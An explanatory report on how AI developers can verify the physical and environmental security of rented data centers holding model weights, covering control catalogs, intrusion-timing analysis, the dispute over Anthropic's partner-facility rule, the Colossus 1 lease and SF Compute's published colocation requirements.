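# Checking the Physical Security of Outsourced Data Centers Used for AI Model Development

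## What has to be checked at a data center someone else runs

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network lines that keep them running. The companies that train AI models (developers) need very large ones. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Few developers own enough buildings of that size, so most rent. In a rented data center, the guards and the staff who replace broken parts and run the cooling don't work for the developer.

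The developer still has its own security rules, and it has to check, mostly from the outside, whether a building it does not run protects its models as well as those rules require. The most important thing to protect is the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Physical security concerns who can reach the machines that hold the weights, and environmental security concerns power, cooling, fire, water and the choice of site. A control is a single measure of either kind, such as a badge reader, a visitor log or a smoke detector.

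### Who holds the keys

In the simplest arrangement, the developer owns the building and decides who may enter, though the guards and cooling engineers often work for contractors.

In colocation, the developer owns the machines but rents space, power and cooling from an operator such as Equinix or Digital Realty. The operator's guards control the gate and the lobby, and its cameras cover the corridors. The developer's machines stand in a locked cage or private room, and the developer decides who gets a key. When a part fails, the developer can send its own technician or pay the operator's staff to replace it, a service called "remote hands".

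A developer that rents computing power from a large cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google has no presence at the data center. The provider owns the machines, employs the technicians and decides who can enter, and most customers never see the inside.

Smaller cloud providers that specialize in AI chips, of which CoreWeave is the best known, have often put their machines in buildings they lease from an operator. The developer then contracts with the cloud provider, which contracts with the operator, which may rent from a landlord. These companies form the hosting chain, and a guard at the far end of it may never have heard of the developer.

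| Arrangement | Doors, guards, cameras | Repairs to the machines | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own building | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Colocation | Operator for the building, developer for its cage | Developer, or the operator's staff on request | Operator |
| Large cloud in its own building | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Smaller cloud in an operator's building | Operator for the building, cloud provider for its hall or cage | Cloud provider, sometimes with the operator's staff | Operator, up to the cloud provider's own equipment |

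Actual contracts divide these responsibilities less clearly. Large cloud providers also lease buildings, so a developer that rents from one may depend on a separate building operator without knowing it. Responsibility for cooling has also become harder to divide since AI machines began to use liquid. Typically the operator runs the chillers and main pipes, while the machines' owner maintains the hoses at the racks, and a leak where they connect concerns both companies.

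A developer at the end of a hosting chain also usually had no say in where the data center was built. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, which the US trade group published in 2026, recommends that security staff help choose a site before anyone buys land or signs a lease, because a badly placed building may need expensive extra measures to reach the required standard.

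### What is at stake

Developers most fear that someone will copy a model's weights. IAPS estimates that the weights of a leading model represent an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief can easily use a copy. The size of the files helps the defender. Nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and sending it out unnoticed is hard. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes more than two hours, which is long enough for someone monitoring the network to investigate. But a terabyte also fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so someone with physical access to the machines may be able to avoid the monitored network altogether.

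An attacker can tamper with a server, cable, cooling unit or power supply before anyone installs it, leaving a way in that software checks may miss. An attacker who gets close to running machines can also measure their power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, who drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, list both among the neglected techniques. They give priority to weaknesses where several vendors and providers share responsibility for the defense, as in most of the hosting chains above.

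AI chips are a target for theft because they are small for their price and easy to resell. Stealing a disk is worse than stealing a chip if the disk holds model weights in readable form, but it does much less harm if the developer encrypted the weights and kept the key elsewhere. Disks also leave the building when they fail and technicians replace them, so someone has to make sure the old ones are shredded.

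Power cuts, fire, water and heat can also cause losses without any attacker. A large training run uses thousands of machines together for weeks or months, and a failure in a few of them can halt the rest. Developers save copies of the partly trained model at intervals, so a power cut normally loses the work done since the last copy. Fire and water can destroy both the machines and the copies. When a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centers in Strasbourg in March 2021, some customers also lost their backups, which were in the same building. Heat acts more gradually. Machines slow down as they warm, then switch themselves off, which stops the run.

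### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers.

Model weights had leaked in other ways before then. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of a Mistral model. In both cases the developer had already shared the files, so the leak did not require a failure of data center security.

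The closest thing to a theft since then is the breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which draws on the company's bulletins, reports that Fireworks discovered on October 6, 2026 that an intruder was using its internal credentials. At first the company had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models. On November 9 it announced that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights", which could mean half-trained models or partial copies of finished ones. The intruder may have reached these files without copying them, and press accounts differ on this point. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "AI-specific data" as stolen, while David says only that the intruder reached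 it.

The second stage of the affair is relevant to hosting chains, although nobody broke into a building. On October 23 attackers hit an outside cloud provider where Fireworks kept its research and development machines, and a day later an intruder reached those machines through the provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the attackers took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, was two links away from the breached provider. Greig reports that it first heard from Fireworks on November 2 and learned only on November 6 that the attackers might have reached its customers' data.

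As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading developer's finished weights has been publicly confirmed, but a theft could go unreported or undetected. IAPS notes that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents at the time of its study, and that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. The same study cites Chinese state hacking groups that stayed inside important US networks for months or years before anyone noticed.

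### The control catalogs

Developers rarely invent their security rules from nothing. Most start from a published catalog of controls, and two are especially common.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls written for federal agencies and also used by many private companies. Its PE family covers physical and environmental protection. Under PE-3, an organization checks each person's authorization before letting them in, logs entries and changes the locks when a key goes missing. Under PE-6, it monitors for break-ins, responds to them and reviews the logs at set intervals. PE-8 covers visitor records, and PE-16 covers equipment that enters and leaves. PE-11 requires enough backup power to shut down in good order or switch to another supply. PE-13 requires fire detection and suppression with their own energy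 source. PE-14 requires temperature and humidity to stay within chosen limits, and PE-15 requires working water shutoff valves that key staff can find.

A separate control, SA-9, requires an organization that uses outside services to make its providers meet its own security requirements, document who is responsible for what, and continually monitor whether the providers comply. SA-9 matters most for a developer in a rented building, because someone else has to carry out every PE control.

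The other catalog is Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, of which 14 are physical. They include guarded perimeters (7.1), entry controls (7.2), continuous monitoring of the premises (7.4), protection from failures of power and other utilities (7.11), equipment maintenance (7.13) and the wiping of storage before disposal or reuse (7.14). An organization does not have to adopt every control, but it lists the ones it has chosen and justifies each one it has left out in a document called the statement of applicability.

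Both catalogs leave many details open. NIST prints many of its controls with blanks for the organization to fill in. PE-8, for example, does not set how long to keep visitor records, so a company that keeps them for 90 days and one that keeps them for three years can both comply. Neither catalog specifies how quickly a guard must arrive. Neither was written with AI in mind, and IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. A draft published in May 2026 has begun to fill that gap.

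### Two meanings of "equivalent"

A developer that requires "equivalent security" at every building where its weights are kept could mean that each building must have the same controls. If the developer's own building has a fence, two badge readers and a guard at night, the rented one must have them too. Anyone with a checklist can verify this with little judgment. But a fence in a field does a different job from a fence in a city center, and a checklist doesn't record the difference.

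Or it could mean the same result, which is to stop the same attackers from doing the same harm, by whatever means. An operator without a fence might make up for it with a stronger cage, which would count as a compensating control. The Security Industry Association leans toward this reading when it asks for layers that can compensate for one another's failures. This reading is fairer to operators whose buildings differ, but it is easier to abuse, because an operator can call almost any arrangement equivalent until someone states what result it has to produce.

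*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, starts with three questions: what must the system protect, against whom, and how much protection is enough? A developer that has not decided whom it is protecting against cannot say whether two sites are equivalent, because a cage that stops a burglar may not delay a team from a foreign intelligence service for long. The research organization RAND has defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker. To decide how much protection is enough, engineers who protect nuclear sites have a rule for calculating whether two sites achieve "the same result."

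### The timely-detection rule

An intruder needs time to get through each barrier, cross the space between barriers and do the job at the end. Guards need time as well, and theirs starts only with an alarm. Somebody has to look at the alarm, decide that it is real and call the guards, who then have to travel. The rule of timely detection, as Aragon states it, compares the two:

time the intruder still needs after the first alarm > time from that alarm until the guards intervene

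Guards arrive in time only if the intruder needs longer to finish after the first alarm than the guards need to get there, however solid the walls are. A barrier that the intruder passes before the first alarm adds nothing to the time the guards have, which is why *PPS Design* (2025), training material from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, lists "delay after detection" among its design principles.

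*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US military design criteria for buildings, gives sample times for an intrusion. An intruder takes 8 to 10 seconds to climb a fence and crosses open ground at 10 feet per second. Breaking through an outer door or window takes 1 to 2 minutes, breaking through a hardened inner door takes 2 to 4, and the work inside takes 3. The nominal total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. If the inner door takes 3 minutes, the middle of its range, and each door sounds an alarm when it opens, guards have 6 minutes left after the outer door's alarm and 3 after the inner door's. Guards who need 5 minutes to respond can still arrive in time if they miss the fence alarm, but not if they miss the outer door's alarm. Aragon calls that last useful alarm the critical detection point.

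Here is how the rule compares two invented sites with little in common.

Site A has a fence with an alarm. Once the alarm sounds, an intruder needs 9 minutes to reach the machines and finish, and the guards need 6 minutes to respond, so the site passes with 3 minutes to spare.

Site B stands on a city street and has no fence. Its first alarm is on the cage around the machines, and after it sounds the intruder needs only 4 more minutes. A guard sits close by and responds in 3, so site B also passes, with 1 minute to spare. Site B fails the checklist because it has no fence, even though the two sites are equivalent by result. It does have less room for error. If someone takes 90 seconds longer than usual to check the alarm, site B fails and site A does not.

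Suppose the operator of site B saves money by having the same guard cover a second building, and the response time rises to 7 minutes. The intruder now finishes 3 minutes before the guard arrives. A checklist would show no difference, because the cage, alarm and cameras are unchanged. The operator changed only the staffing schedule, which it keeps and the developer may never see.

The answer also depends on what the intruder came to do. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on the same subject, counts the time an intruder spends getting in and getting out. That makes sense for theft, because a thief has to leave with the disk. But an intruder who came to attach a device to a server has succeeded once it is in place, so the time spent getting out shouldn't count. The same building can therefore pass against theft and fail against tampering. The time needed also depends on the method.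 Copying a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, far longer than the guards need at either site, but pulling a disk out of its slot takes seconds. A developer should do the calculation for the fastest method that would work.

Alarms sometimes fail, so a serious assessment also needs the probability that each one goes off and that somebody believes it. Aragon requires the comparison to hold along every path an intruder might take, including the loading dock and roof. The rule is very little help in assessing the risk from a technician with a valid badge, who may trigger no alarm. The useful controls against such a person are those that limit what one individual can do alone, such as an escort or a second person at every repair.

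The same comparison applies to environmental failures. If the cooling stops, the staff need to notice and either restore it or shut the machines down safely in less time than the machines take to overheat. A temperature sensor that nobody watches at night creates the same problem as site B's missing guard.

### Where the evidence comes from

A developer that wants the result, and not just the list, has to learn things like response times, staffing schedules and what happens to failed disks. The operator knows these things, and there may be two other companies in between. The evidence a developer can get comes in several forms:

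- A contract promise: the cloud provider or operator undertakes to keep certain controls in place and answers for it if it does not.
- An audit report, such as a SOC 2 report: an accountant examines the controls a company says it has.
- A certificate: an outside body confirms that a company meets a standard such as ISO 27001, usually on a page or two.
- A site visit: the developer's own people, or someone they send, walk through the building and can time the guard.
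- Continuous records: door logs, alarm histories and temperature readings reach the developer as the equipment produces them.
- Hardware attestation: a chip signs a statement about the hardware and software that are running, whichever building it is in.

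## Anthropic's rule on partner facilities and the dispute over its cloud providers

To judge this kind of evidence, a developer needs a rule that states what security a partner's building must provide. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had such a rule in its 2025 security policy. In November 2025, a disagreement emerged among people inside and outside the company about whom the rule was meant to keep out.

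### The 2025 rule

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers catastrophic risks from its models. Until 2026 it grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-3 applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

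To show that it was, the company had to work out the threats, put suitable controls in place, plan audits of those controls, and document how its models would meet these other three criteria even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards".

That wording is consistent with reading "equivalent" to mean achieving the same result. A partner could use different controls as long as Anthropic could explain how they met the criteria. Anthropic expected its own controls to include physical security, so in principle the explanation also had to cover a partner's physical security, such as its doors and guards.

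But the rule required only documentation, mostly for readers inside the company. Anthropic would set out its case in a report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Those two decided whether the safeguards were good enough and had to approve them again at least once a year. The board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the report, and the public got a summary. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy. The policy did not specify whether anyone had to visit a partner's building.

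In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company met each criterion, and it deals with partners in one sentence. They must have "equivalent security controls", including these nine:

- multi-factor authentication
- code review by more than one person
- access according to a person's role
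- integrity verification
- logical separation, which keeps systems apart by software
- protections against insider threats
- audit logs
- penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in
- approval controls for deploying a model

This is closer to the other reading of "equivalent", which is the same controls at every site. None of the nine is specifically a building control, such as a guard, a camera, a visitor log or the shredding of failed disks. Some could extend to a building, since a penetration test can include an attempt to talk one's way past the front desk, and protections against insiders can include background checks on technicians. But the list doesn't show whether Anthropic asks for either.

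The physical measures that Anthropic describes for itself mostly concern offices. They include layered office security, monitoring, guest management and the destruction of storage media. Its examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and the coercion of employees, and it lists attacks on cloud providers under supply chains. The two controls it explains at most length would do little against someone with physical access to a server. Limits on outgoing bandwidth make it slow to send weights over the network, but they don't stop anyone from carrying out a disk. The two-party rule requires a second person to approve an employee's request for access to weights, but a technician at a cloud provider can open a server without making such a request. Encryption may still protect the weights if the technician can't get the key.

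Outsiders can't tell from the published rule whether Anthropic had building requirements for its partners. Anthropic describes the list as a selection and mentions more than 100 new controls in all. Its security program also draws on NIST SP 800-53, which includes a family of controls for buildings, and a company has good reasons not to publish how its partners guard their sites. The rule also leaves out environmental security almost entirely because its purpose is to prevent theft, so a partner with poor fire protection could comply.

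### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, put the case against Anthropic in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). He started from the premise that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and argued as follows:

1. The policy promised protection from "corporate espionage teams". It made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it must cover them.
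2. Claude's weights are in many of these companies' data centers. Habryka inferred this from the number of cloud regions in which customers could use Claude. He thought that most were ordinary data centers without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds.
3. Anthropic cannot see what happens there. It probably had no camera feeds and no tamper-proof record of who had reached the machines. Even if it did, it would struggle to confirm where the servers were, what the cameras covered or whether the logs were accurate.
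4. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the team could alter the access logs or divert a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.
5. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a running machine could extract the weights without much difficulty.

The policy did exclude some attackers: state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka concluded that this exception did not cover the cloud providers, because a provider's own staff would not need an unknown flaw, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to about ten.

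Habryka had not inspected any data center. His inference from cloud regions is still reasonable, although a region can contain several buildings and Claude may not run in all of them. His claim about extracting weights relies on general knowledge of hardware security and on a paper in which Anthropic described protections that he believed were uncommon in practice. Another participant objected that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data. Habryka replied that attacks on the hardware itself would still work.

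The fourth step, in which an executive of the provider approves the theft, matters most to anyone trying to check a building. The timely-detection rule depends on the guards being on the defender's side. If the provider's management is behind the theft, it also employs the guards, keeps the door logs and answers the customer's questions. A site visit would then show only what management wanted the visitor to see. The developer would need evidence the provider cannot alter, such as a signature made by a chip.

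Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing, though he did not think the company was being especially reckless. In a postscript he added that Microsoft, which had just begun to offer Claude, had a reputation for weaker data center security than Amazon or Google, so a wider set of attackers might succeed there. He said he was not at all confident about this and gave no evidence beyond the reputation.

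### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models and that "cloud environments are no different". He said it had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. His reply therefore gave readers no way to check his assurance.

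Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with a senior executive's backing. Habryka says Clinton replied briefly that a policy change on May 14, 2025 had dealt with the concern. Anthropic (2026) describes that change on its policy updates page as a minor revision to a footnote. ASL-3 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state was involved.

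Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued more directly that the May 14 change put the threat Habryka described out of scope, and said this point was separate from Clinton's. The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same protections in every cloud without having designed any of them to stop a provider's own executives.

Karnofsky also doubted that the threat was real. He did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. Habryka responded that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which would also have seemed too risky for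 a large company to try. Both percentages are personal guesses, and the discussion included no data that could test them.

Karnofsky's better argument concerned the purpose of ASL-3. For models at this level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and theft by a large cloud company would not appreciably increase that danger. Habryka found this reasonable but said readers of the policy would not have guessed it. Neither discussed the indirect risk that someone else could steal the copy from the cloud company's systems, where it would probably be less protected and known to fewer people.

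### Whether a supplier's staff are insiders

By this point the disagreement had narrowed to the meaning of "insider". The footnote in Anthropic's policy described a basic insider as someone without access to "systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider as someone who had lasting access or could request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and left sophisticated ones out of scope. It did not state whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

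Karnofsky thought it natural to include partners' staff. He cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition, which covers anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources, including vendors and repair staff. He argued that people with authorized access are hard to defend against no matter who employs them, and that a company already has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them.

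Habryka replied that the footnote was attached to the words "internal employees" and that the policy dealt elsewhere with suppliers. He had discussed the question with between 5 and 15 people, many with some cybersecurity background, and came away confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He estimated that the broad definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. He was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. These figures are also his own, and he did not explain how he arrived at the headcounts.

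Karnofsky disputed the numbers. He believed most people who met the definition worked at Anthropic, and that partners did not have thousands of employees with authorized access to model weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote referred to people with access to the systems, a much larger group. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around but still did not know why the footnote was worded differently.

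This leaves three possible readings, and they give different answers for the people who work in a rented building.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Provider's technician who can open the servers but may not access the weights | Provider's executive with authorized access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | Anthropic promises protection | Anthropic promises protection |
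| Anyone with access to systems that process weights (the footnote's wording, applied to suppliers) | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky's clarification) | Anthropic promises protection | Out of scope |

Habryka and Karnofsky therefore agreed that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from an ordinary technician with building access and tools. To know whether it was keeping that promise, Anthropic would need to know how each provider supervises repairs. Karnofsky's impression was that the company did have this protection, though he said that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that the company had this protection. Neither produced evidence about a particular building before the exchange ended.

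Another commenter noted a problem with excluding insiders at all. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over the account of someone who already has access. If the policy excludes a large group of people, the criminal gangs it promises to protect against can get in through one of them.

Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer, and that the policy's level of detail had probably been a bad idea.

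### What changed in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, was a complete rewrite that replaced lists of required controls with arguments about risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, though the specifics may change. It also recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that the theft of its weights would not make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely.

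The main text of version 3.4 has no equivalent of the old criterion on partners' environments. The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Partners' buildings still matter because a convincing argument about theft has to cover the places where the weights are, but Anthropic decides how much to write about them. It can therefore judge a building by how well its protection works, but outsiders no longer have a specific requirement to ask about.

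In a passage of the new policy directly relevant to Habryka's complaint, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, the second-highest of RAND's levels, for much more capable AI. It adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Anthropic could stop worrying about theft by Google. No such regime exists yet, and until one does, Anthropic recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers outside it.

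Anthropic now describes its actual safeguards in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company calls the old lists of controls "overly rigid". It says that its security program protects against most attackers without state backing, including corporate spies, and that it considered physical attacks. It describes ten notable controls, such as bandwidth limits, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, but none concerns a building. Anthropic also confirms in the report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve its main models. A version of Claude for national security work runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance.

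The February report also keeps sophisticated insiders out of scope. It still defines them by access to "systems that process model weights", the phrase Karnofsky could not explain three months earlier, and leaves unclear whether a supplier's staff can be insiders.

The next Risk Report came out on August 14, 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks was the largest cause of the changes, including those to the appendix on weight security. Outside scrutiny of these reports is limited so far. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review but had not asked for one. Anthropic also allows itself to redact material to comply with third-party contracts, so a confidentiality clause in a lease could keep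 facts about a building out of the published version.

The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, covers physical security more explicitly. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added goals for "datacenter physical security" and platform security, saying that both matter more as it builds its own data centers and uses more "bare-metal" machines, which a customer rents without the provider's usual software layer. It aims to make most of the improvements in this part of the roadmap by July 1, 2027. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't name the new physical measures or say whether they will apply in partners' buildings.

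Anthropic has put other work ahead of physical security before. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a very small simulation of the company's work under extreme security, with isolated networks and similarly strict physical controls. In October the company reported that it had broadly achieved the goal but had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". It had also considered studying whether confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, could cover the whole development of a model, but it chose two other projects.

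### The Colossus 1 lease

In May 2026, between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, the developer of the competing Grok models. xAI built the site in a former factory in 2024 and later filled it with more than 200,000 AI chips. Anthropic was to start using it within about a month, and the agreement allows an exit on 90 days' notice. Anthropic presented the lease mainly as a way to serve more Claude users, which requires keeping the weights of finished models in the building.

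The security terms of the lease are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who guards the building, whose technicians repair the machines, or whether Anthropic has the right to inspect.

The lease makes the argument about insiders more concrete, because the company that owns the building also trains competing models. The same is true of Google, but Google rents computing power to many customers and would risk losing them if it stole from one. A company with few tenants has less reputation at stake, although the rent gives it a reason not to steal. Anthropic has left the definition open, so SpaceX's technicians could count as corporate spies, insiders or neither.

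A developer in this position has about four weeks before its models arrive. The table shows which kinds of evidence could be ready by then and what 90 more days would add. The checks Anthropic carried out are not known, so the table describes what is generally feasible at a site like this.

| Evidence | Within about a month | Within a further 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Contract promise | Yes, if the parties agree on terms before signing | Breaches may come to light |
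| Audit report covering several months | Only if the operator already has one | A new one could cover three months at most, and the auditor still has to write it |
| Certificate | Only if the operator already has one | A new one is unlikely |
| Site visit | Yes, including a test of how fast the guards respond | Repeat visits, some unannounced |
| Continuous records | Possibly, if the door and alarm systems can send data out | Enough data to see what is normal |
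| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the chips support it and the developer has prepared its software | Continues with every restart |

Most companies rely on audit reports and certificates, but these are the kind of evidence that fits this timetable worst. An operator that built a data center for its own use may never have needed to show a tenant an auditor's report, so the site visit becomes much more important. A small team can walk the perimeter in a day, open a door that should set off an alarm and time the response, and ask what happened to the last ten failed disks. A developer that brings its own locks and cameras for the rooms that hold its machines also depends less on the operator's records.

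A developer could also start by sending only older or smaller models, or weights whose encryption keys stay elsewhere until it has verified what software the machines are running. It could send its most capable models once the visit has gone well and the door logs have arrived for a few weeks. This costs money because expensive chips would do less valuable work in the meantime, and a developer short of computing power will want to skip this precaution.

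The 90-day exit gives the tenant some leverage if it discovers a problem, but it's too slow to be a security measure. A developer that suspects a break-in needs to remove its weights within hours and can deal with the lease later. When the tenant leaves, someone also has to confirm that every disk that held weights has been wiped or destroyed, including failed disks that were put in storage.

### What other developers publish

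OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Its most detailed public statement on securing such infrastructure is *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which proposes six kinds of protection. One is physical and operational security for data centers, including access controls, round-the-clock monitoring, a ban on carrying data storage devices in or out, and rules requiring two people to be present. Another is a set of audits specific to AI, on the grounds that developers need assurance when other companies' infrastructure holds their intellectual property. These measures cover more of what happens inside the building than anything in Anthropic's list for partners. But OpenAI proposed them as goals for the industry and did not say which ones its own providers had to meet.

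Meta runs its own data centers and also rents from CoreWeave. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits Meta to restricting access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts, with protections against theft as far as these are technically feasible and commercially practicable. The framework has no separate rule for models in a partner's building. Theft is not a concern for the many models whose weights Meta has released to the public, but it may be for those it keeps private.

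Google DeepMind has an advantage because its parent company designs and runs most of the data centers it uses. DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for dangerous models, but leaves the choice of building controls open. According to Google's general description of its infrastructure, when Google keeps servers in another company's data center, it adds its own physical controls to the operator's, such as biometric identification, cameras and metal detectors. Google then needs to trust the operator less, because an intruder who gets past the operator's guards still has to get past Google's controls. The operator remains responsible for power, cooling and the outer perimeter, and the description does not explain how Google checks them.

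## A colocation contract: the facility requirements published by SF Compute

A contract has to specify what a partner's building must have, even if the developer's policy doesn't, because the operator needs to know what it is agreeing to provide. Most of these contracts are private, but SF Compute, which runs a marketplace for renting AI chips, publishes its requirements for the colocation buildings where it places machines. The document, *Colo Requirements* (2026), took effect on July 7, 2026.

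The standard site is small, with 2 megawatts of power for 1,024 chips, and most of the requirements concern keeping the machines running. Under SF Compute's marketplace terms, a listing gives the price, start time, duration, number and type of machines, and the data center's region. The requirements still matter to anyone who rents through the marketplace, because a customer who knows only the region has to rely on SF Compute's choice of building.

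### A frozen text and three tiers

SF Compute doesn't edit a version of its facility requirements after publishing it. It publishes changes as a new version at a new web address, keeps the old one online, and cites a specific version in each contract. SF Compute explains that this way, a signed agreement always leads to the exact text the parties agreed to. If contracts cited a page that could change, SF Compute could put an operator in breach by editing it. In a later dispute, the two companies would first have to establish the page's earlier wording.

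The drawback is that the security requirements stay the same while attackers improve. SF Compute expects leases of about five years, so an operator that signs now could still be working to version 1 in 2031. A developer would want a clause that requires the operator to adopt newer versions by a deadline and settles who pays. *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), a guide to colocation contracts by the US law firm Morgan Lewis, similarly suggests that service standards could rise during the term if the parties expect performance to improve.

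Each requirement belongs to one of three tiers:

- Core: the building must meet it.
- Nice-to-have: SF Compute scores it, and may accept a miss if the operator commits to fixing it.
- Reference: SF Compute collects the information, such as the location or the length of the lease, but does not pass or fail the site on it.

SF Compute does not publish the points for each scored item or a minimum total.

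A site that misses a Core requirement can still get a contract if it commits to meeting the standard within a fixed period. SF Compute's example is a 60-day diligence term sheet, a preliminary agreement that gives the operator time to close the gaps. Sixty days is long enough to install badge readers but too short to obtain a first SOC 2 Type II report, which has to cover months of operation. The published text doesn't rule out installing machines before the period ends, so a developer would add a term barring weights from the building until someone has checked the missing items.

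### What the building must have

SF Compute requires a site to have badge readers at its access points, visitor logs, and a mantrap, which is a small room whose second door opens only after the first has closed. The site must have staff around the clock and let SF Compute in at any hour. It must also have "measures preventing unauthorized entry" to the hall and unauthorized access to the hardware, and it must allow a physical or virtual inspection on request. SF Compute lists all of these as Core requirements, and a perimeter fence and a single-tenant cage as Nice-to-have.

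The environmental requirements are more exact. Generators and cooling must have at least one more unit than the full load needs, an arrangement called N+1. Generators must start within 30 seconds, and the operator tests them at least monthly and under load every year. The operator's fuel supplier must respond within 24 hours. Batteries, which sit in a separate fire-rated room, typically carry the load for 9 to 10 minutes. If a generator fails to start, staff therefore have about nine minutes to start the spare or shut the machines down safely. Smoke detectors must be the type that samples the air to detect smoke very early. SF Compute lists a second power feed from the grid and a temperature between 68 and 71°F as Nice-to-have.

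SF Compute lists three certificates as Core requirements: a SOC 2 Type II report, ISO 27001 and PCI-DSS (the payment card industry's security standard). It lists TIA-942 and EN 50600, two standards written for data centers, as Nice-to-have.

SF Compute sets no comparable numbers for security. The list has no guard response time and no period for keeping visitor logs. It does not mention cameras, background checks, the destruction of failed disks, fire suppression or leak detection. The certificates may cover some of these. An operator can meet the staffing requirement with people in a network operations center, who watch the equipment remotely, so a building with nobody inside at night could pass.

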